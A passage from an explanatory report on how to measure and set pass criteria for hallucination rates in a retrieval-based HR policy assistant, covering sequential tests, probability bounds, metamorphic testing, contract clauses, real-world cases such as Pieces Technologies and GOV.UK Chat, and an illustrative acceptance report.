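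Each factor is the probability of the result at a rate of 0.2% divided by its probability at 1%. If the true rate is 1%, the factors average 0.99 × (0.998/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.2 = 1, so the score has no tendency to grow. At higher rates, it tends to shrink. By Ville's inequality, a score of this kind that starts at 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so the risk of wrongly accepting the assistant is at most 5%, however often the evaluator checks. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) uses the same threshold, one divided by the permitted error rate, to build intervals that remain valid at every check.

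| Hallucinated answers so far | Accept after this many answers | Size of a fixed test that allows this many failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 373 | 299 |
| 1 | 574 | 473 |
| 2 | 775 | 628 |
| 3 | 976 | 773 |

The fixed test is smaller in every row, but the evaluator has to choose the row before starting. If the evaluator plans for 299 answers and finds one hallucination, the assistant fails, and the evaluator cannot extend the test to 473 answers. With the sequential rule, the evaluator can continue to 574. The sequential test accepts the assistant after about 620 answers on average if the true rate is 0.2%, and after about 410 if it is 0.05%. The evaluator can also give up at any time, for example after three failures in the first 100 answers, without increasing the risk of wrongly accepting the assistant.

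Sequential testing is still subject to the rule of three. To show that the hallucination rate is below 0.1%, with at most a 5% chance of passing a system at that limit, any test needs at least 2,995 answers without a hallucination. A sequential likelihood-ratio test of 0.1% against 0.02% needs at least 3,743.

At low rates, the choice of formula greatly affects how many answers a test needs. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a stopping rule for repeated answers to one prompt. The rule adds a margin, valid at every sample size, to the measured rate and compares the total with a limit. With a limit of 1% and a 5% error allowance, it would need about 32,300 answers without a failure, compared with 373 for the bet. The rule needs so many because its margin does not shrink when failures are rare.

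*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) warns that a decision to stop testing can be invalid if the model changes during the test or certain questions are put first. For the bet, the evaluator should shuffle the questions and freeze both the assistant and the documents until the test ends.

Choosing the next question adaptively makes it harder to guarantee an interval's coverage. Wang and colleagues' proof that Cer-Eval's intervals stay valid under repeated checking covers only fixed groups of questions. According to *CELEUS*, the practical version changes the groups using answers it has already graded, and its intervals can then lose their stated coverage. Adaptive selection also does not always save work. Hsu and Shekhar found that drawing questions uniformly sometimes beat their more elaborate rules. A question with a tiny chance of selection could have a huge weight, so the evaluator has to bet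 cautiously and the interval shrinks slowly.

### Sound bounds for a single question

All of these methods treat the assistant as a closed box. An evaluator with access to the language model's internal calculations can sometimes prove that a failure has at least a certain probability. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) does this for harmful replies to one fixed prompt.

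A language model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its possible replies therefore form a tree, and the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities along its branch. If a search finds several separate harmful branches, the total probability of a harmful reply is at least the sum of their probabilities. This lower bound needs no confidence level because the search reads the probabilities directly instead of estimating them from a sample.

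The full tree is far too large to search, so Nazeri and colleagues compare the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless examples, then explore the branches that most resemble the harmful ones. If this comparison is a poor guide, the search finds fewer harmful branches, but the bound remains correct.

In one experiment, the researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, for dangerous instructions and allowed the search to generate about 1,000 tokens. At one setting, the proven lower bound on the probability of a harmful reply was about 6 in 10 million. Ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens found no harmful replies and gave an interval from 0 to 4.9%. At a lower temperature, which makes unlikely tokens rarer, the lower bound fell below one in a billion billion.

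The true probability could therefore be anywhere between 6 in 10 million and several per cent. The method can disprove a claim of zero but cannot show that a rate is low. In principle, one could get an upper bound by adding up the probabilities of complete harmless replies and subtracting the total from one. But a policy answer has so many acceptable wordings that the total would probably stay far below one.

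The method also requires that a reply that has become harmful stay harmful whatever follows, which fits the rule that one unsupported claim makes an answer hallucinated. It is harder to find a grader that can label unfinished replies correctly, which the method also needs. The main experiments used a list of forbidden words, but no such list can identify unsupported claims about leave. If an automated judge labels the replies, its false alarms can make the "proven" bound too high. The employer would also need a model that exposes its token probabilities and internal activity, which usually means one it runs itself.

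If these conditions hold, the method could settle a dispute over whether the assistant will hallucinate when asked a particular question. Suppose the search finds replies containing the invented deadline of 31 March, with a total probability of 0.2%. If staff ask that question 5,000 times a year and the search returns the same passages each time, the assistant will invent the deadline about ten times a year or more.

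### Searching for failures

Developers often want examples of failures more than they want a rate. One way to find them is metamorphic testing, which changes the input or the documents and checks whether the answer changes as it should. The evaluator does not need an answer key for every question. For the policy assistant, useful checks include:

- **Rewording:** "Can I roll over my holiday?" and "Can I carry forward unused leave?" should get the same answer. If one reply says five days and the other ten, at least one is wrong.
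- **Removing the passage:** If the evaluator deletes the carry-over paragraph from a test copy, the assistant should say that it cannot find the limit. If it still replies "five days", the number came from another document or from the model's training.
- **Adding irrelevant text:** A new paragraph about parking should not change the answer about leave.

An answer can pass these checks and still be wrong. If the search returns the 2023 policy for both wordings, the assistant will say "ten days" twice and pass the rewording check.

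In *When Knowledge Changes*, Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026) applied 11 kinds of change to RAG systems on five datasets. Some changes altered the documents before indexing, and others altered the passages after the search. Of more than 28,000 altered cases, 4.9% to 10.2% broke the expected relation, depending on the dataset. The two levels of change exposed largely different faults, so testing only the language model with altered passages would have missed many. Retrieving more passages, using a stronger model and reordering the search results together fixed 43% of the faults the researchers tried to repair.

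A violation rate of 4.9% is the share of altered cases that produced a violation. It cannot be used as a hallucination rate because nobody knows how often similar changes occur in practice. Adding another thousand cases of the kind that most often causes violations would raise the figure even if the system stayed the same.

In *RAG-TESTER*, Maiztegui, Ayerdi and colleagues (2026) generated questions to find failures. Some questions were about hard-to-read passages, some could not be answered from the documents, and some were about parts of the documents that no other question covered. In 72,000 runs across 24 combinations of models, an automated judge reported 21,633 failures, or 30%. Questions from a simpler generator led to 20,293 failures. The 30% comes from a deliberately difficult test and includes incomplete answers as well as unsupported ones.

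A search for errors can produce an error rate only if the evaluator knows each question's chance of selection. *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation* (Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues, 2025) compared seven ways of choosing test cases for a small model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. On one dataset, choosing reviews by the model's confidence found about 85 errors in 200 tests, while random sampling found 17. Without correction, 85 errors in 200 would suggest an error rate of 43%, but the true rate was 7.75%. The researchers could correct for this because they knew the selection probabilities. Even so, random sampling was among the best methods for estimating accuracy. These errors were much more common than the hallucinations in the policy example, so the methods may rank differently at very low rates.

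Trick questions written by hand have no known selection probabilities, so their results can't be weighted to estimate a hallucination rate. The failures they reveal can still guide a second test that does estimate one. Suppose a search shows that the assistant often fails when the folder contains an older version of a policy. The evaluator can count the logged questions about such policies and grade a new random sample of them. The estimate must exclude failures from the original search, because the search selected them for being failures.

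### Choosing a design

For the policy assistant, it makes sense to run a search during development, then a weighted or sequential test once the developers have fixed the problems found. The evaluator should choose the design before seeing any results, because each design supports a different claim.

| Design | Cost | Main assumption | Permitted claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversampling with weights | 1,000 graded answers in the example, plus sorting the log | Known traffic shares and random selection within each group | An overall estimate with an interval, and an upper bound for each group |
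| Importance sampling | A pilot that finds failures, then a graded sample | A known, non-zero chance of selection for every question that could fail | An overall estimate, which is more precise if the pilot found the main kinds of failure |
| Sequential test | 373 graded answers for a 1% limit if none fails, and about 200 more for each failure | Questions in random order and an unchanged assistant | "The rate is below 1%", with at most a 5% risk of wrongly accepting the assistant |
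| Sound lower bound | A search through possible replies to one question | Access to the model's probabilities and a correct grader for unfinished replies | "This failure has at least this probability", with no upper limit |
| Rewording and passage removal | Many automated runs, plus people to confirm the failures | A correct expectation of how the answer should change | "These defects exist", with no rate |

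## Setting a pass criterion and reporting the result

The manager still needs a rule for deciding whether staff may use the assistant. A testable rule specifies the questions it covers and sets a limit on the hallucination rate for each severity class, at a stated confidence level. It also requires the assistant to answer most of the questions that the policies cover, because otherwise an assistant that refused every question would pass. "Zero hallucinations" cannot be the rule because no sample of questions can show that the assistant meets it.

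### A clause for the policy assistant

Suppose the employer calls its three severity classes minor, moderate and severe, where a severe error costs someone money, leave or a legal right, or puts the employer in breach of its obligations. The contract with the supplier could then say:

> The evaluator will draw 4,742 questions at random from all those that staff typed into the assistant between 1 December 2025 and 30 November 2026, excluding greetings and requests to draft text. The supplier will not see the selection before the test. The assistant will answer each question once, with its live settings. Two HR specialists will grade every answer against the policies in force on 1 December 2026, using the definitions in Annex A, and a third will settle disagreements. The assistant passes if no more than 1 answer contains a severe hallucination, no more than 15 contain a severe or moderate hallucination,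 no more than 78 contain any hallucination, and at least 86% of the questions that the policies answer receive a relevant, supported reply.

The first three counts are the highest that still show, with 95% confidence, that the true rates are below 0.1%, 0.5% and 2%. The fourth condition shows that the true share of useful replies is above 85%. An assistant must meet all four conditions to pass, so the risk of passing an assistant that breaches any particular limit is still at most 5%. The second and third counts include the more serious classes, so a severe error stays in the total even if a grader downgrades it to moderate.

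At these limits, staff could still receive up to 1,000 severe hallucinated answers a year. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm they cause. If a severe error costs the employer £200 on average to put right, these errors could cost up to £200,000 a year. The manager can compare that with the time the assistant saves and the mistakes HR staff make when answering the same questions by email.

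Severe errors can be a large fraction of the total. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences of AI-written medical notes. They found hallucinations in 1.47%, and judged that 44% of these could affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

The 85% minimum is a little below what a large public system has reached. GOV.UK Chat, which draws on the UK government's published guidance, answers 88% of the questions within its scope, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). The minimum is stricter in that it counts only relevant, supported replies, so an assistant cannot meet it with safe but vague answers.

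### Why the clause allows one severe error

A test that allows no severe errors needs only 2,995 questions to show that their rate is below 0.1%. The clause uses 4,742 because a good assistant can easily fail the shorter test by chance.

| True rate of severe errors | Passes with none in 2,995 | Passes with at most one in 4,742 | Passes with at most two in about 6,290 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
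| 0.05% | 22% | 31% | 39% |
| 0.02% | 55% | 75% | 87% |
| 0.01% | 74% | 92% | 97% |

An assistant with a true rate of 0.02%, a fifth of the limit, would fail the shorter test almost half the time. Using the longer test, which allows one error, reduces this to a quarter of the time, but each grader has to work about 474 hours instead of 300, and somebody has to write more answer keys. The employer and supplier have to choose which test to use before it starts.

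These test sizes assume that the graders find every severe error. If they catch only 80%, the test needs about 5,930 questions. An employer that cannot run a test that large should raise the limit. A limit of 1% for severe errors needs 473 questions with one failure allowed, but it would permit 10,000 severe errors a year.

### Where zero still belongs

Developers should aim for zero hallucinations by treating every confirmed one as a defect and looking for its cause. A limit of 0.1% can look like permission for 1,000 bad answers per million, but zero works badly as the official target because people can move towards it by making the system refuse more questions, grading leniently or choosing easier tests.

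A zero-error rule also works for known defects. The evaluator keeps a list of questions that the assistant once got wrong, such as the one that produced the deadline of 31 March, and blocks any release in which one of those errors returns. The list is finite, so the evaluator can check all of it. However, if a defect appears in one run out of 20, ten runs will miss it about 60% of the time. After 60 clean runs of a question, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence that the error appears in fewer than 5% of runs.

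Developers can satisfy such a list without fixing anything else, for example by adding "the carry-over limit is five days" to the assistant's instructions. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) rules out fixes aimed at specific queries because the chatbot covers hundreds of thousands of pages. The policy assistant's list should therefore include new wordings of each question and questions about other policies that have an outdated copy. Removing the old copies would fix all of these, while the extra instruction would fix only one.

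### The Pieces Technologies case

Texas has already challenged a company, Pieces Technologies, over the very low hallucination rates it advertised for software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. The company claimed a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000. The two limits are equal, so a buyer could learn how the rates differ only from their definitions.

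In September 2024, the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, alleged that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals. At least four large Texas hospitals used the products, according to Healthcare Dive. Pieces denied any wrongdoing and told HIPAA Journal that it "believes strongly that it has accurately set forth its hallucination rate". The two sides settled without a fine, which left the accuracy of the figures unresolved.

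For five years, if Pieces advertises such a figure, it has to disclose what the figure means and how it was calculated. It can instead hire an independent auditor to substantiate the claims, as Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* explains. Pieces also has to tell customers about known risks and limitations of its products, according to the National Law Review. Pieces can ask to end the agreement after one year.

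Pieces would have needed about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries with no severe hallucinations, or about 474,000 with at most one, to support a severe hallucination rate below 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence. It had enough summaries, having announced more than 5.4 million, according to Fierce Healthcare, but physicians would need 30,000 hours to check 300,000 of them, even at six minutes each.

Pieces used a method that needs less physician review. It told Healthcare Dive that its system selects random summaries, a second AI flags any that may contain a severe hallucination, and a physician reviews and corrects the flagged ones. The resulting rate depends on what share of severe hallucinations the second AI catches. If it catches half, 300,000 screened summaries with no confirmed error support an upper bound of 2 in 100,000, compared with 1 in 100,000 if it catches them all.

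That catch rate is hard to measure. At the advertised rate, all 5.4 million summaries would contain at most about 54 severe hallucinations, and finding them would require an independent search. A buyer would also want to know whether the advertised rate counts errors before or after the physicians correct them, since a correction helps the hospital only if it happens before anyone uses the summary.

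The case concerned clinical summaries, and the settlement binds only Pieces. But the employer's own contract can also require a supplier to define a figure and explain how it was calculated, since that takes almost no extra effort if the supplier has done the work.

### How a good result loses its value

Testing many versions and reporting only the best is an easy way to get a misleading result. Suppose a supplier has ten versions, all with a severe-error rate of exactly 0.1%, and tests each on a separate set of 4,742 questions. Each has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 40%. To keep that overall chance at 5%, each version would need a stricter test of about 7,430 questions. Unlimited retests after a failure also raise the chance of passing by luck. Choosing one version using the developers' questions and putting only that one through the acceptance test takes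 fewer test questions.

Reusing the same test questions causes a further problem, because developers adapt the assistant to them. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, using a language model that repeatedly proposed changes to a classification program. Over 200 rounds, they compared each proposed change with the current version on a fixed test set of 2,000 or 10,000 examples. Under some common rules for accepting changes, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes were not improvements when checked on 50,000 separate examples.

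The researchers' own method showed the language model only whether the test had accepted a change, and required stronger evidence as the search went on. None of the changes it accepted was false, and the final program was within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternative. The experiment did not involve documents, but a development team that sees its failed test questions after every release is in much the same position.

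Telling the policy assistant's developers only "pass" or "fail" would keep the test questions secret, but it would also hide the errors they need to fix. The evaluator can instead give them the failed questions, move those questions to the known-defect list and draw a completely new sample for the next test. A log of a million questions is large enough for repeated sampling, but grading each new sample takes each grader another 474 hours.

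A result can also become outdated even if the questions stay secret, because the documents change. The UK technology department (DSIT) reported in its October 2025 public record for GOV.UK Chat that the searchable content was about 100,000 pages and that the number changes daily. No test of a collection like that can describe it exactly for more than a day. The 400 staff policies change more slowly, but one badly handled update can matter more than a change of model.

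The mix of questions shifts too. Suppose the employer revises many policies in January and leaves the old copies in the folder, so that superseded-version questions rise from 7% to 20% of traffic. Even if the assistant's hallucination rate on each type of question stayed the same as in the held-back test, its overall rate would rise from 1.5% to 1.9%.

### Retesting and sampling live answers

A schedule for the policy assistant might look like this:

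| When | What the evaluator does | What triggers action |
|---|---|---|
| Before every release, including a new prompt | Runs the known-defect list and newly generated probes | A known defect returns, or invented answers increase |
| New language model or search system | Repeats the acceptance test with new questions | The assistant fails any condition in the clause |
| A policy changes | Asks about every fact that differs between the two versions | An answer uses the old version |
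| Every week | Has people grade 100 random live answers | One severe error, or ten hallucinated answers within four weeks |
| Every three months | Sorts a new sample of logged questions into strata | The mix has changed enough to move the overall rate |
| Every year | Repeats the acceptance test | The assistant fails any condition in the clause |

The weekly sample takes each grader ten hours. If the true rate is 1.2%, four weeks of answers contain about five hallucinations, and the count reaches ten only about 2.5% of the time. If the rate rises to 3%, the count reaches ten about three-quarters of the time. The sample detects rare errors much more slowly. If the rate of severe errors rose from 0.02% to 0.1%, the evaluator would need 30 weeks of samples to have a 95% chance of seeing one. The full test therefore has to be run after a change of model, and a single severe error in the weekly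 sample justifies an investigation.

The weekly samples add up to 5,200 random answers over a year. These could replace the annual test if the assistant and its documents stayed the same all year, but in practice at least one of them will probably have changed.

Staff complaints are useful for finding defects but are a poor measure of the error rate, because an employee who believes a wrong answer has no reason to complain. Feedback can also be sparse. At Stanford's hospitals, where clinicians use a system called ChatEHR to question patients' records, only about 5% of users rate its replies, and a third of those ratings are negative (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026, *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*).

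A dispute in Britain shows what happens when outsiders cannot see the results of live checks. The Home Office uses one AI tool to summarise asylum interviews and another to answer caseworkers' questions about country policy. Open Rights Group, which campaigns against the tools, reports in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026) that 9% of summaries in the pilot were inaccurate or incomplete, and that spot checks in live use found a higher error rate. It also reports that Home Office experts checked 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July, and that nobody checks the policy tool's text. Alex Norris, the minister responsible, had told Parliament in April that the summary tool is only an aid and cannot decide a claim (Norris 2026, in *Asylum*).

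A 0.3% sample is not necessarily too small, because the number of answers checked matters more than the share. For the policy assistant, 0.3% of a year's answers would be 3,000. The complaint that the policy assistant isn't checked is more serious, if accurate, because no sample of interview summaries can show how often that assistant makes mistakes.

### Evaluations in live use

GOV.UK Chat, also a RAG system, is the closest published case to the policy assistant. The Government Digital Service ran two pilots before opening it to all GOV.UK app users in May 2026. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a website, and reviewers scored 1,084 of the question-answer pairs. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the app over four weeks, and the team reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions within the chatbot's scope.

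Measured accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90%. The remaining 10% is not a hallucination rate, because assessors called an answer accurate only if it met all the standards of published government content, and many of the "inaccurate" answers dealt with only part of the question. The team separately assesses whether answers stick to the retrieved guidance, but the 90% figure does not show how well the chatbot does on that criterion. If the 90% comes from the 1,338 reviewed answers, its 95% confidence interval is about 88% to 92%. Subject experts and automated tools shared the grading, so the true figure could fall outside that range if the automated tools made errors.

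The Stanford evaluation measured unsupported claims directly. Between 9 September and 1 December 2025, staff had 16,427 conversations with ChatEHR. Shah and colleagues took a 10% sample, which contained 719 summaries of patients' records. Software divided each summary into chunks. For each chunk, it retrieved up to 200 similar passages from the patient's record, and the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether they supported the chunk.

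The average summary had 2.33 unsupported claims, of which 0.73 had no basis in the record and 1.60 contradicted it. Half of the summaries had two or more, so at least half would count as hallucinated answers under the policy assistant's definition. A pilot in July found 2.49 per summary, so live use was not noticeably worse.

These figures depend on the judge, which could wrongly flag a claim if the search missed the passage supporting it. They also cover only summaries, about 30% of the replies in the sample. Shah and colleagues concluded that benchmarks prepared in advance could not cover open-ended use, because nobody knew what clinicians would ask. For predefined tasks, they keep labelled test sets and rerun them whenever a supplier updates or retires a language model.

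Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) summarises a preprint by Bodanki and colleagues, which studied software from Epic, a large supplier of medical records systems, at seven hospitals. An automated detector flagged 11.79% of the 40,452 claims in 671 summaries. This is a rate per claim, and the summaries averaged about 60 claims each. If the flagged claims were spread evenly, a typical summary would contain about seven, and almost every summary would contain at least one.

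The detector disagreed with physicians on nine (3%) of the 295 claims used to validate it. If all nine were false alarms, and the detector made them at the same rate elsewhere, the true rate would be closer to 9%, but if they were misses, it would be higher than 11.79%. The claims came from five summaries, which are too few to tell which is the case.

### A filled-in report

The raw counts matter most in a report, because readers can recalculate everything else from them. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, an evaluation of AI advice in African primary care, for example, reports hallucinated content in 50 of 1,469 responses (3.4%, 95% interval 2.5% to 4.5%). The evaluators had not explained 20 of the 50 well enough for them to be classified, so the policy assistant's grading form should require a reason for every flag.

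The report below uses invented results for the policy assistant.

**Policy assistant: acceptance test, December 2026**

| Condition | Result | 95% bound (one-sided) | Required | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe hallucinations | 1 of 4,742 (0.02%) | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% | Pass |
| Severe or moderate | 12 of 4,742 (0.25%) | Below 0.41% | Below 0.5% | Pass |
| Any hallucination | 57 of 4,742 (1.2%) | Below 1.5% | Below 2% | Pass |
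| Relevant, supported replies to answerable questions | 3,924 of 4,361 (90%) | Above 89% | Above 85% | Pass |

| Item | Details |
|---|---|
| System | Assistant version 3.2, with the supplier's exact identifiers for the language model and the embedding model; live prompt, search settings and temperature |
| Documents | 400 policies in force on 1 December 2026, plus the outdated copies still in the searched folder; hashes recorded before the test |
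| Questions | Random sample of questions typed by staff from 1 December 2025 to 30 November 2026, without greetings and drafting requests; developers had seen none of them |
| Definition | An answer is hallucinated if the current policies do not support every claim in it, including hedged claims and citations |
| Grading | Two HR specialists graded separately and a third settled disagreements; kappa 0.71 |
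| Refusals | 349 of 4,361 answerable questions; 372 of 381 unanswerable ones |
| Hallucinations among answers given | 57 of 4,021 (1.4%) |
| Known defects | 38 questions, 60 runs each; no error returned |
| Versions tested | One; first attempt |
| Expected over a year | About 12,000 hallucinated answers, of which about 200 severe; the bounds allow up to 15,000 and 1,000 |
| Main weakness | The bounds assume that graders found every error. If they missed one in five, the bound for severe errors would be 0.13%, above the limit |
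| Valid until | 30 November 2027, or an earlier change of language model, search system or many policies |
| Permitted claim | "In a test of 4,742 staff questions, one answer contained a severe hallucination. This supports a rate below 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence, for similar questions and the version tested." |
| Claim not permitted | "The assistant does not hallucinate." |
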